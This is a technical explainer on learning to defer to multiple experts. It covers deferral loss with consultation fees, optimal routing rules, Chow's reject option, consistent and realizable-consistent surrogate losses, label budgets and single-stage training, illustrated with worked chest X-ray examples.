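# Learning to defer to multiple experts with a label budget: single-stage and two-stage training

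## Deciding whether to predict or to defer, and to whom

Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that studies classifiers that can pass a case to an expert instead of answering it themselves. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example an X-ray to a diagnosis or a card payment to "fraud" or "legitimate". Most classifiers answer every case, even when the answer is doubtful. When a classifier defers, the expert's answer becomes the system's answer. The expert can be a person, or a larger model that costs more to run. If several experts with different skills and prices are available, the system has to decide whether to defer and to whom.

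The standard methods for learning to make that decision need the correct class of every training example and every expert's answer to it. Paying for all those answers conflicts with the system's purpose, which is to consult experts sparingly.

### One image and three possible readers

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into K classes, such as healthy and pneumonia. Two doctors can also read the images. The generalist is cheap to ask, while the specialist radiologist is more accurate but charges more. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses a chest X-ray classifier working with a single radiologist as its motivating example. The second doctor and the prices below are invented for illustration.

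The predictor is a classifier that returns a class h(x) for an image x. The experts are numbered 1 to J, where J is 2 here, and expert j gives the answer m<sub>j</sub>. The router, r, decides who answers. It returns 0 for the predictor and j for expert j. It has to choose from the image alone, because the hospital pays as soon as a doctor looks at it. Consulting expert j carries a fee β<sub>j</sub>, on a scale where one wrong diagnosis counts as 1. A fee of 0.10 means that the hospital considers ten consultations as bad as one mistake.

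The deferral loss is the cost of whatever the system did. For an image x with true class y, it is

$$L = \mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\,\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y] \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[r(x)=j]\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]+\beta_j\bigr)$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. Only one of the J + 1 terms can be non-zero, since only one party answers. If the predictor answers, the loss is 0 or 1. If the radiologist answers for a fee of 0.25, the loss is 0.25 for a correct reading and 1.25 for a wrong one. The number of classes K does not appear in the formula, but y, h(x) and every m<sub>j</sub> are each one of the K classes.

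Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2022), in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*, use this loss without the fees. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, allow any bounded cost for each expert and suggest a weighted error plus a constant, which covers the version above. The formula assigns the same cost to every kind of mistake, as does most of the theory, which keeps the algebra short. In medicine, however, a missed disease is usually worse than a false alarm. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, build a fraud detection system around this difference in costs.

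### The best possible rule

Suppose the hospital knew all the relevant probabilities. Let η<sub>k</sub>(x) be the probability that an image like x belongs to class k, and a<sub>j</sub>(x) the probability that expert j reads such an image correctly. If the predictor answers with class k, the expected cost is 1 − η<sub>k</sub>(x), so it should name the most probable class, which gives an expected cost of 1 − max<sub>k</sub> η<sub>k</sub>(x). If expert j answers, the expected cost is 1 − a<sub>j</sub>(x) + β<sub>j</sub>.

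What the router does with one image has no effect on the cost of any other. The lowest average loss therefore comes from taking the cheapest action on each image separately:

$$r^*(x)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } 1-\max_k \eta_k(x)\;\le\;\min_j\,[\,1-a_j(x)+\beta_j\,]\\[2pt] \arg\min_j\,[\,1-a_j(x)+\beta_j\,] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With fees, the router picks whoever has the lowest expected error plus fee (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026, *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*). Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved the version with one expert and no fee in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, and Verma and colleagues extended it to J experts.

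For one image, the predictor gives its top class a probability of 0.70. On similar images, the generalist (expert A) is right 85% of the time and the radiologist (expert B) 95% of the time.

| Who answers | Probability of being right | Expected error | Fee | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Expert A, generalist | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.10 | **0.25** |
| Expert B, radiologist | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

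The system defers to A. The radiologist is ten points more accurate, but that is worth only 0.10 on this scale and costs 0.15 more in fees.

If radiologist B's fee falls to 0.15, B's total cost is 0.20 and the image goes to B instead of generalist A. The switch happens at a fee of 0.20, where the difference between the two experts' fees equals the difference between their accuracies. If B's fee stays at 0.25 and A's rises to 0.20, A's total cost is 0.35 and the predictor and B tie at 0.30. The rule as written gives ties to the predictor, so the predictor handles the image. If consultations were free, B would read this image and every other image on which B was the most accurate of the three.

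The best choice depends on the image as much as on the fees. If the predictor had given its top class 0.90, its expected cost would have been 0.10, and the generalist could at best have tied with it, by never being wrong. On an image that suggests a rare condition, the predictor might have a 0.50 probability of being right, the generalist 0.55 and the radiologist 0.90. Their expected costs are then 0.50, 0.55 and 0.35, so the radiologist is the best choice despite the higher fee. An expert's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide. The router needs an estimate of how accurate each expert is on similar images, and learning to make that estimate is most of the difficulty of training.

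The rule does not depend on whether the two doctors tend to make the same mistakes, because only one of them will answer. It also does not depend on how an expert reaches a diagnosis. Mozannar and Sontag allow the expert to see information that the classifier lacks, such as a patient's history, but this affects the rule only by raising a<sub>j</sub>(x).

Verma and colleagues think it sensible to consult only one expert when each consultation has its own expense, such as a consulting fee. When a second or third opinion costs almost nothing, they propose asking a small group of experts and combining their answers.

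### Rejection at a fixed cost

The idea of a classifier that can decline to answer came long before the idea of modelling who answers instead. C. K. Chow described the best rule for when to decline in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). In Chow's model, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and declining has a fixed loss c. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, formally state that the classifier should predict when its expected error is below c, decline when it is above c, and do either when the two are equal. With c = 0.25, the classifier answers only if it is at least 75% confident. With two classes, declining can help only if c is below 0.5, the average loss from guessing. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that the literature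 typically treats c as a constant even though the real loss from declining may vary.

On the image in the table, Chow's rule with c = 0.25 leads to the same decision as the deferral rule: the predictor should not answer, because its confidence is only 70%. But Chow's rule does not select a doctor, and the decision would be the same even if both doctors were very inaccurate on such images.

To deal with this, *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer. Its example is a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A model that rejects at a fixed penalty would pass these cases to a doctor, even if the doctor is worse at them and the patient would be better off with the model's answer. Suppose the model is right on 60% of such cases and the doctor on 50%. Chow's rule with c = 0.25 sends them to the doctor,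 while the deferral rule keeps them, whatever the doctor's fee.

Madras and colleagues also proved that learning to reject is a special case of learning to defer. If the outside decision-maker has the same loss on every case, the two training objectives are identical for suitably chosen penalties. In the hospital example, a generalist who was right on 85% of every type of image and charged 0.10 would amount to a fixed rejection cost of 0.25, the 0.15 error rate plus the charge. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, also treats abstention as deferral to one expert with a constant cost. Deferral therefore improves on rejection only when the expert's skill varies from case to case. Where it hardly varies, Chow's threshold will do nearly as well, and it requires only a reasonable value for c, with no expert answers for training.

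### Why training needs a surrogate loss

In practice, η<sub>k</sub>(x) and a<sub>j</sub>(x) are unknown, so the system has to learn its decisions from examples. The most direct approach, choosing the predictor and router with the lowest average deferral loss on the training data, is very hard.

The deferral loss is hard to minimise directly because it changes in jumps. A model scores each possible action and takes the one with the highest score. A small change in the scores usually leaves the same action highest, so the loss stays the same until another action overtakes it, and then the loss jumps. Neural networks learn by following the slope of the loss downhill, but here the slope is zero almost everywhere. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing*, give these jumps as the reason direct minimisation is intractable for most families of models.

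Mozannar, Lang and colleagues found that learning to defer is computationally hard even with two classes, one expert, and a predictor and router that each divide the data with a straight boundary. They proved that, even when some such pair makes no errors, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair that beats a coin toss by any fixed margin, unless NP and RP, two classes of computational problems that theorists generally believe to be different, are the same. Without deferral, linear programming solves the corresponding problem efficiently. They also gave an exact method based on integer programming, but it is practical only for problems of moderate size.

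Training usually minimises a surrogate loss, a smooth function of the scores, in place of the deferral loss. But a smooth loss can have its minimum in the wrong place. Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues give an example in which the system may also acquire extra information for the expert it selects. Expert 1 costs 0.10 without the information and 0.90 with it, while expert 2 costs 0.20 either way. The best choice is therefore expert 1 without the information. One natural-looking surrogate multiplies a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the information. With exponential losses, it rates each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs, which is 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2. Even perfect training on unlimited data would therefore select expert 2, because the surrogate includes the high cost of using expert 1 with the information, an option the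 best choice avoids.

A consistent surrogate avoids this problem. A surrogate is consistent if, whenever training brings a model's average surrogate loss toward its lowest achievable value, the average deferral loss also approaches its lowest achievable value. In the limit, the system then makes decisions as good as those of the optimal rule above. Mozannar and Sontag found the first consistent surrogate for deferral to a single expert with more than two classes. Verma and colleagues found the first ones for several experts, and showed that an earlier method, which fitted the predictor and the experts as a weighted mixture, was inconsistent.

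Some results also show how fast the second gap closes. For a router choosing among fixed experts, Montreuil and colleagues prove that the deferral gap is at most 2√(C₀u), where u is the surrogate gap and C₀ is an upper limit on the cost of any one decision. In the hospital that limit is 1.25, the cost of a wrong reading by the radiologist. A surrogate gap of 0.01 then guarantees a deferral gap of at most about 0.22, which is large compared with the 0.05 difference between the options in the table. Reducing the bound to about 0.022 requires a surrogate gap of 0.0001. A trained system may do far better than these worst-case figures, but they show that a consistent method is not necessarily accurate.

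Consistency in this sense assumes that training can choose among all possible functions, but real models come from a limited family. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues built a small artificial problem that a pair of straight boundaries solves without error, and the existing methods, including consistent surrogates, all failed to find a good pair. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that consistency describes where the minimum lies but not how training behaves on the way there. Inconsistency is probably best treated as a reason to doubt a surrogate from the start, but a consistent surrogate still has to be shown to work on data.

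### Expert labels and two kinds of budget

The consistent surrogates for several experts need a full training table. Each row holds an example, its true class, and the answers of all J experts. In the hospital the first few rows might look like this:

| Image | True class | Generalist's answer | Radiologist's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pneumonia | pneumonia | pneumonia |
| 2 | healthy | pneumonia | healthy |
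| 3 | pneumonia | healthy | pneumonia |
| 4 | healthy | healthy | pneumonia |

The entries in the last two columns are expert labels. Training uses them to check whether each expert was right. The generalist was right on images 1 and 4, and the radiologist on images 1, 2 and 3. An expert label is distinct from the true class, even when doctors supply both. In the chest X-ray example of Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, the true class might come from the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the expert label from one radiologist who took no part in that consensus.

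The expert columns are the expensive part of the table. With 10,000 images and two doctors, the full table contains 20,000 readings. If the finished system defers 5% of its cases, it would need only 500 readings for its next 10,000 images, a fortieth of the number used to train it. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) criticize the standard methods for this in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, and set out to train with fewer expert labels. The true classes are already known in their setting, so they only have to choose which expert to ask about which example. Hospitals and banks also seldom have a full table. Alves and colleagues point out that existing records often contain answers from only one or a few experts for each case, and that collecting the rest could be very costly or even unfeasible.

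A label budget limits how many expert labels are bought for training, whereas a deployment budget limits how often the system may consult experts once it is in use. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues write the deployment budget as a cap on the share of cases that the system defers. Alves and colleagues give each expert an individual limit, reasoning that without one the best policy may be to send every case to the same outstanding person, who could not handle them all. A project can have one kind of limit without the other. A hospital might have money for only 3,000 training readings but a radiologist with time to spare every day afterwards, or it might have a complete archive of past readings but nobody free on weekends.

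The fee in the deferral loss is the charge for consulting an expert on a new case during deployment. It excludes the money spent on training labels, even if the same doctor is paid for both. A fee can sometimes replace a deployment budget. For classifiers that decline to answer rather than defer, Franc and colleagues proved that requiring answers on at least a given share of cases leads to the same kind of threshold rule as a fixed penalty for declining. Similarly, a hospital that defers too often could raise the fees in the loss until it defers less. Alves and colleagues doubt that fixed fees are adequate in a real workplace, where the staff on duty change from day to day, and prefer to impose limits when the system assigns cases. Adjusting the fees does not, however, reduce the number of readings in the full training table.

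There are two main ways of training on that table. In single-stage training, the system learns the predictor and the deferral rule together by minimising one surrogate loss. In two-stage training, it learns the predictor first, freezes it, and then learns a router that chooses between the predictor and the experts.

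## Single-stage training: scoring the classes and the experts together

Single-stage training treats "ask the radiologist" as one more answer that a classifier can give. An ordinary classifier computes K scores for an image, one per class, and names the class with the highest score. A single-stage system computes K + J scores, one for each class and one for each expert. It names a class if that class has the highest score, and sends the image to expert j if expert j does.

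Mozannar and Sontag introduced this design for one expert, and Verma and colleagues extended it to several. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag only had to give an image network 11 outputs instead of ten. They also tried a separate network for the deferral score and saw identical results.

### The additive loss and what it learns

Training first turns the scores g<sub>1</sub>, …, g<sub>K+J</sub> into positive shares that add up to 1, using the softmax function:

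$$p_i=\frac{e^{g_i}}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+J}e^{g_l}}$$

The shares p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>K</sub> belong to the classes, and p<sub>K+1</sub> to p<sub>K+J</sub> belong to the experts. For an image with true class y, the surrogate loss is

$$L=-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log p_{K+j}$$

The term −log p<sub>y</sub> is the logistic loss that most classifiers use. It is 0 when the true class has the whole share and grows without limit as that share approaches 0. The sum adds the same kind of term for every expert who was right. An expert who was wrong gets no term, and loses share because the true class and the correct experts gain it.

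In the hospital's training table, only the radiologist read image 2 correctly, so the loss there has two terms, one for "healthy" and one for the radiologist. Both doctors read image 1 correctly, so the loss there has three terms, whose shares can total at most 1. The loss on that image is lowest when each share is a third, which gives 3 log 3, or about 3.3. The sum runs over all J experts, so the loss can't be fully computed if an expert's label is missing.

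To see what the model learns, average the loss over many images like x. The true class is k with probability η<sub>k</sub>, and expert j is right with probability a<sub>j</sub>, so the average is

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\eta_k\log p_k-\sum_{j=1}^{J}a_j\log p_{K+j}$$

Every share now has a weight. When the shares must add up to 1, a sum of this form is smallest if each share is proportional to its weight. The class probabilities add up to 1, so the total weight is one plus the sum of the accuracies, and the best shares are

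$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\sum_{i}a_i},\qquad p_{K+j}=\frac{a_j}{1+\sum_{i}a_i}$$

The denominator is the same for every share, so it does not affect their order. An expert has the highest share when the expert's accuracy is above every class probability and every other expert's accuracy. Without fees, the optimal rule is to choose the class or expert with the highest share.

Suppose an image could belong to one of three classes, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and two experts classify such images with accuracies 0.8 and 0.6. The denominator is 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.4.

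| Action | Probability of being right | Target share |
|---|---|---|
| Name class 1 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Name class 2 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Name class 3 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Defer to expert 1 | 0.8 | **0.33** |
| Defer to expert 2 | 0.6 | 0.25 |

Expert 1 correctly gets the image. Class 1 has a target of only 0.29, although its probability is 0.7. A third competent expert would lower that target further, which is one way extra experts can cause underfitting.

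Using one network both to classify and to decide when to defer can reduce the amount of training data needed. Mozannar and Sontag compared their single-network loss with a method that trains one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert is right, then defers if the second is more confident than the first. Their simulated expert was always right on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and guessed on the rest. With 2,000 training images, the single network reached 70.1% system accuracy, compared with 62.3% for the pair of networks.

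### Adding fees

The additive loss above ignores what the experts charge. Mozannar and Sontag also gave a more general version that accepts any cost for each action. It weights each action's −log p by the highest cost among the actions minus that action's own cost, so cheap actions pull harder. A fixed constant C can replace the highest cost, provided that no action ever costs more than C. In the hospital, the worst outcome is a wrong reading from the most expensive expert, so C is one plus the largest fee, β<sub>max</sub>:

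$$L=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(C-\mathbf{1}[k\neq y]\bigr)\log p_k-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\bigl(C-\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]-\beta_j\bigr)\log p_{K+j}$$

Averaged over images like x, the weight of class k is C − (1 − η<sub>k</sub>) = β<sub>max</sub> + η<sub>k</sub>, and the weight of expert j is C − (1 − a<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub>) = β<sub>max</sub> + a<sub>j</sub> − β<sub>j</sub>. Both contain β<sub>max</sub>, so the ranking depends only on η<sub>k</sub> for the classes and on accuracy minus fee for the experts, which is the optimal rule with fees.

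The hospital's fees of 0.10 and 0.25 give C = 1.25. If there are only two classes, the image that the generalist should read has these targets:

| Action | Probability of being right | Fee | Average weight | Target share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the likelier class | 0.70 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.275 |
| Name the other class | 0.30 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.159 |
| Defer to the generalist | 0.85 | 0.10 | 1.00 | **0.290** |
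| Defer to the radiologist | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.275 |

The generalist wins, and the predictor and the radiologist tie, just as their expected costs do.

C has to be large enough to keep every weight at or above zero. If a weight were negative, training could lower the loss without limit by pushing that action's share toward 0. But a large C also gives weight to actions that should have none. With 100 classes instead of two, the constant part of the weights would add up to 25.5 and the informative part to only 2.45. The target would be 0.036 for the generalist and 0.034 for the more likely class, and a real network could easily miss that difference. Verma and colleagues cite earlier findings that deferral models tend to underfit when consultations carry a cost.

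### One yes-or-no question per score

Verma and colleagues also proposed a one-vs-all loss, which keeps the K + J scores but drops the softmax. Each score answers a separate yes-or-no question: is this class k, or is expert j right about this image? With φ(t) = log(1 + e<sup>−t</sup>), which is small when t is large and positive, the loss is

$$L=\varphi(g_y)+\sum_{k\neq y}\varphi(-g_k)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}\Bigl(\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\varphi(g_{K+j})+\mathbf{1}[m_j\neq y]\,\varphi(-g_{K+j})\Bigr)$$

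Training raises an expert's score when the expert is right and lowers it when the expert is wrong. The shares no longer have to sum to 1. At the minimum of the loss, 1/(1 + e<sup>−g</sup>) equals the probability itself, so the five actions in the example without fees would have values of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.6, in the same order as before. Verma and colleagues proved that both losses are consistent.

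The two losses differ in how well they estimate each expert's accuracy. An estimate is calibrated if, among the images where the model gives an expert a 70% chance of being right, the expert is right on about 70%. The one-vs-all loss produces that estimate directly. With the additive loss, one has to undo the common denominator:

$$a_j=\frac{p_{K+j}}{1-\sum_{i=1}^{J}p_{K+i}}$$

With the exact targets from the example, this gives 0.33/0.42 = 0.8 for expert 1 and 0.25/0.42 = 0.6 for expert 2. If training instead gives expert 1 a share of 0.40 and leaves expert 2's at 0.25, the denominator falls to 0.35. Expert 1's estimated accuracy becomes 1.14, which is impossible for a probability, and expert 2's rises from 0.60 to 0.71 although nothing about expert 2 has changed.

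Verma and colleagues tested for both faults on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts. They capped the accuracy estimates at 1, then measured the average gap between estimated and actual accuracy. In one test, every expert was a copy of a single expert that was right 70% of the time on five classes and guessed on the other five. As the number of copies rose from 4 to 20, the gap stayed near 2% for the one-vs-all loss and near 4.5% for the additive loss.

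Another test used four experts, one of whom always guessed. The researchers raised the accuracy of the other three on five classes from 20% to 95%. Under the additive loss, the error in the estimate of the guessing expert's accuracy grew almost steadily as the others improved, apart from a dip at 80%. A hospital that showed its staff these estimates would be telling them that a doctor who guesses is better than chance. Under the one-vs-all loss, the error barely changed.

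Better calibration did not always mean better decisions. In the test with identical experts, the one-vs-all loss gave higher system accuracy with up to 12 experts, but the additive loss gave higher accuracy with 20, even though it was still less well calibrated. This can happen because the system's decision depends only on which action ranks highest, and the choice among identical experts does not affect expected accuracy.

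The one-vs-all loss did better on more realistic data. Verma and colleagues used photographs of skin lesions, images of galaxies and posts containing hate speech. They again simulated the experts, adding increasingly accurate ones until there were ten. On the lesions and galaxies, the additive loss sometimes produced a system less accurate than a classifier that could not defer, while the one-vs-all loss never did. The two losses performed about equally on hate speech.

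Calibration matters most when the estimates are used for more than ranking. With trustworthy accuracy estimates, the hospital could change a fee after training and subtract the new one. It could also choose a group of experts to consult. When Verma and colleagues did this with ten experts, a simple selection rule chose groups that were too large under both losses, though less so with one-vs-all. A more careful rule worked well with either loss. Not every softmax has the calibration problem. Mao notes that Cao and colleagues proposed an asymmetric softmax in 2023 that can give valid probability estimates.

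### A general family of additive losses

The additive loss can look like a lucky guess that happens to have the right minimum. Mao and colleagues showed in 2023 where it comes from. Write h for the chosen action, which can be a class or an expert, and c<sub>j</sub> for the cost of deferring to expert j. Deferring never counts as naming the true class, so the deferral loss is equal to

$$\mathbf{1}[h\neq y]+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\mathbf{1}[h\neq K+j]-\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)$$

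The last sum does not depend on the model, so training can ignore it. What remains is a weighted sum of ordinary classification errors, as if each image had several correct labels. Any good surrogate ℓ for classification can replace them:

$$L=\ell(y)+\sum_{j=1}^{J}(1-c_j)\,\ell(K+j)$$

With the logistic loss and no fees, this is the additive loss again. Other choices include the generalized cross-entropy, (1 − p<sup>q</sup>)/q with q between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute error, 1 − p, which is the same formula at q = 1. The theory assumes that no cost is above 1. If a wrong reading by the radiologist costs 1.25, its weight is −0.25, and the logistic version can fall without limit, which is the problem that C prevents.

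Mao and colleagues also bounded the deferral gap, which is how far the deferral loss is from its best value. For the logistic version with J experts, the deferral gap is at most (J + 1)√2 times the square root of the surrogate gap. If the surrogate gap is 0.01, the deferral gap can be up to 0.42 with two experts. With ten experts the bound is 1.56, which guarantees nothing when costs cannot exceed 1. They point out that extra experts also lower the best achievable loss, so a system with a looser bound is not necessarily worse.

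It did not in their experiments, where they trained a very small network to defer to larger ones using generalized cross-entropy with q = 0.7. On CIFAR-10, system accuracy rose from 73.3% with one expert to 77.1% with two and 78.7% with three. With fees of 0.30 to 0.34, the third expert added only 0.1 points. These fees raise the cost of a wrong answer above 1, which the theory does not cover, although generalized cross-entropy is bounded and so cannot grow without limit. The reported accuracies do not subtract the fees, so they do not show whether the consultations were worth the fees.

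The routing is clearer in a further test on CIFAR-10, where one expert was perfect on three classes, another was perfect on three others, and each guessed on all classes outside its own three. The system sent only 3.6% of images from the first expert's classes to the second expert, and 3.3% of images from the second's classes to the first. It classified 93% of the images from the remaining four classes itself. Its accuracy was 92.2%, versus 91.4% for the one-vs-all loss, and Mao and colleagues call the two results comparable.

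### When the model cannot fit everything

Consistency guarantees little when the model comes from a limited family, and Mozannar and Sontag give an example. The expert classifies a large group in the data perfectly, but no straight boundary can separate that group's classes. A straight boundary does separate the classes well in a second, smaller group. If the predictor can only draw straight boundaries, it should leave the large group to the expert and fit only the small one, because a predictor trained on both groups may fit neither.

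The additive loss has this weakness because it includes −log p<sub>y</sub> on every image, even those the expert already handles. Mozannar and Sontag multiplied that term by a number α whenever the expert is right. In 200 randomly generated problems of this type, the standard loss (α = 1) only matched the separately trained models, while α = 0 beat them by 6.4 percentage points on average (95% interval 3.7 to 9.1).

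Setting α to 0 does not always work, however. Suppose that on some group of images the predictor can be right 90% of the time and the expert is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. With α = 0, the correct class gets weight only when the expert is wrong, so the class the predictor would choose has an average weight of 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, against 0.8 for the expert. The system would defer to the expert even though the predictor is more accurate. Mozannar and Sontag treat α as a setting to tune.

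Realizable consistency is a more principled requirement. A problem is realizable if some model in the chosen family has zero deferral loss. A surrogate is realizable-consistent if, on every such problem, minimising it within that family leads to a model with zero deferral loss.

The requirement is narrower than it may appear, because zero loss means that the predictor or expert that answers is never wrong and charges no fee. If every expert has a positive fee, even one deferral makes the loss positive, so the only realizable problems are those that the predictor can solve alone. The property therefore constrains deferral only when at least one expert is free.

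Mozannar and colleagues showed that the additive and one-vs-all losses for one expert are not realizable-consistent. An older loss, which treats the predictor and expert as a weighted mixture, has the opposite profile. Mozannar and Sontag proved that it is realizable-consistent but not consistent, and on CIFAR-10 it learned never to defer. For one expert, Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that puts both shares inside the same logarithm:

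$$L=-2\log\bigl(p_y+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,p_{K+1}\bigr)$$

If the expert is right, the loss is zero whenever the shares of the true class and the expert add up to 1, regardless of how large each share is. The predictor therefore doesn't have to learn to classify images that the expert can handle.

Mozannar and colleagues could not tell whether this loss was also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, provided that the expert's cost is the expert's error. They also explained that the earlier bounds were not enough because they include a term for what a limited family of models loses compared with choosing the best scores for each image separately. In deferral, that term can stay above zero even when a model with zero loss exists.

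In exchange, the scores learned with the new loss contain less information. Suppose the true class is certain and the expert is right 80% of the time. With the additive loss, the expert's target share is 0.44, from which we can recover the 0.8. The loss with the joint logarithm is smallest when the true class has the entire share. The decision is still correct, but we can't recover the expert's accuracy from the scores.

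On real data with one expert, the accuracy gains were too small to separate from noise. Mao, Mohri and Zhong tested six losses on hate speech, records of criminal defendants and CIFAR-10 images with human labels. Their best loss led on all three, but by at most 0.16 points, with standard deviations across three runs of 0.25 to 0.85. The losses differed more in how often the system deferred to the expert. With their two new losses, the predictor handled about 77% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 64% to 68% for the other four.

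### Realizable-consistent losses for several experts

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended this approach to J experts. Their loss uses a decreasing function Ψ in place of the negative logarithm. Without fees, and with R for the number of experts who are right about an image, it simplifies to

$$L=(1-R)\,\Psi(p_y)+\sum_{j:\,m_j=y}\Psi(p_y+p_{K+j})$$

If no expert is right, this is ordinary classification. If one is right, the loss is the same however the share is split between the true class and that expert. If two or more are right, the factor 1 − R is negative, which rules out the logarithmic loss because it can then fall without limit. This happens, for example, when two correct experts each hold half the share and p<sub>y</sub> approaches 0.

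The best-supported choice is Ψ(u) = 1 − u. The loss then reduces, with or without fees, to

$$L=\sum_{k\neq y}p_k+\sum_{j=1}^{J}c_j\,p_{K+j}$$

This is the average deferral loss of a system that picks its action at random, using the shares as probabilities. That helps explain the realizable guarantee. If some model always chooses an action with zero deferral loss, multiplying its scores by a large number moves nearly all the share to those actions and brings the surrogate loss close to zero. A model that keeps choosing actions with positive deferral loss can't bring it that low. Mao and colleagues also proved that this surrogate loss is consistent, with a deferral gap of at most K + J times the surrogate gap.

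The general family of 2023 with the mean absolute error gives the same formula plus a term that does not depend on the model. The two losses therefore have the same slope everywhere and lead to the same trained system, so in this case the 2025 work added the guarantee rather than a new loss. The criticism that the 2023 family lacks realizable consistency applies to its logistic version.

The theorem covers generalized cross-entropy for every q above 0, but a small example casts doubt on values below 1. Suppose the true class is always the same, both experts are right on 90% of images and both are wrong on the rest, and the model must give every image the same scores. Always predicting the true class makes no errors, and its surrogate loss approaches 0. Yet at q = 0.7, splitting the share evenly between the experts gives a loss of about −0.33 on the images they get right and 1.43 on the others,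 an average of −0.15. Minimizing the loss would therefore favour a system that is wrong on 10% of images. At q = 1 the same split gives an average of 0.10, so the correct system has the lower loss. q = 1 therefore looks safer when several experts are often right on the same images.

Unlike the additive logistic loss, this loss is not convex in the scores, so it may have local minima that are not global. Its gradient also becomes very small when the good actions hold almost no share, so training can stall early. And because the minimum puts the whole share on the best action, it provides no estimate of anyone's accuracy.

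Mao and colleagues tested the q = 1 loss on four image collections, with five runs on each. They simulated two experts, neither of which charged a fee. One was right on the first 30% of classes and the other on the next 30%, and each was wrong on all other classes. They compared the q = 1 loss with two others. One was the logistic version of the 2023 family, which here is the additive loss. The other, from Verma and colleagues, must be the one-vs-all version, since their softmax loss would be the same as the additive loss.

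| Images | Accuracy: one-vs-all | Accuracy: additive | Accuracy: 2025 loss | Share answered by the predictor, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 92.0% | 92.2% | 63%, 67%, 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1% | 64.9% | 65.4% | 40%, 49%, 34% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 65%, 79%, 27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.6% | 50.9% | 51.1% | 47%, 46%, 22% |

The 2025 loss is the most accurate on every dataset, but it never beats the better of the other two by more than half a point. Mao and colleagues claim only to match earlier losses on data like these. The one-vs-all loss beats the additive loss only on the house numbers, so its better calibration does not make it more accurate in general.

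The deferral rate changes most. On CIFAR-10, the 2025 loss nearly reproduces the ideal division, with 40% of images going to the predictor and 30% to each expert. On Tiny ImageNet, it sends 46% of images to the second expert, who knows only 30% of the classes, so at least 15% of all images go to an expert who is certain to be wrong. On the house numbers, it defers 73% of the time, compared with 21% for the additive loss, and scores 0.3 points higher. A fee of 0.006 per consultation would cancel that gain, unless the hospital or bank retrained the system with the fee included.

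The 2025 losses won clearly on artificial data that a linear model could classify without error. With q = 0.7 and q = 1 they came close to 100% accuracy, while neither of the earlier losses found a nearly error-free system. But each expert in that test was right only where the ideal model would have consulted that expert, and in the image tests the experts knew different classes, so two experts were rarely or never right about the same input. Without such overlap, the 2025 loss has the same form as the one-expert loss of 2024, so the experiments hardly test the case that made the extension difficult. Overlapping expertise is normal in a hospital, where most doctors agree on most X-rays, and Mao and colleagues list it among the things still to test.

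## How extra experts can weaken single-stage training

In single-stage training, adding an expert can make a deferral system worse because each expert changes the loss from which the predictor learns. The optimal rule would not get worse, since it can ignore any expert who is not worth consulting. But the trained predictor can underfit, making many errors even on its own training examples. Both fees and the number of experts can cause underfitting, and a remedy for one may not help with the other.

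### Fees blur the classes

When experts charge fees, the constant C in the additive loss gives every wrong class a weight of C − 1 on every image. This weight equals the largest fee, so it is 0.25 when the fee is 0.25.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022), in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, recognised this as label smoothing, a technique that deliberately gives wrong classes a little weight. But here, with 100 classes, the 99 wrong ones get a total weight of 24.75 and the true one gets 1.25, so 95% of the class weight goes to wrong classes.

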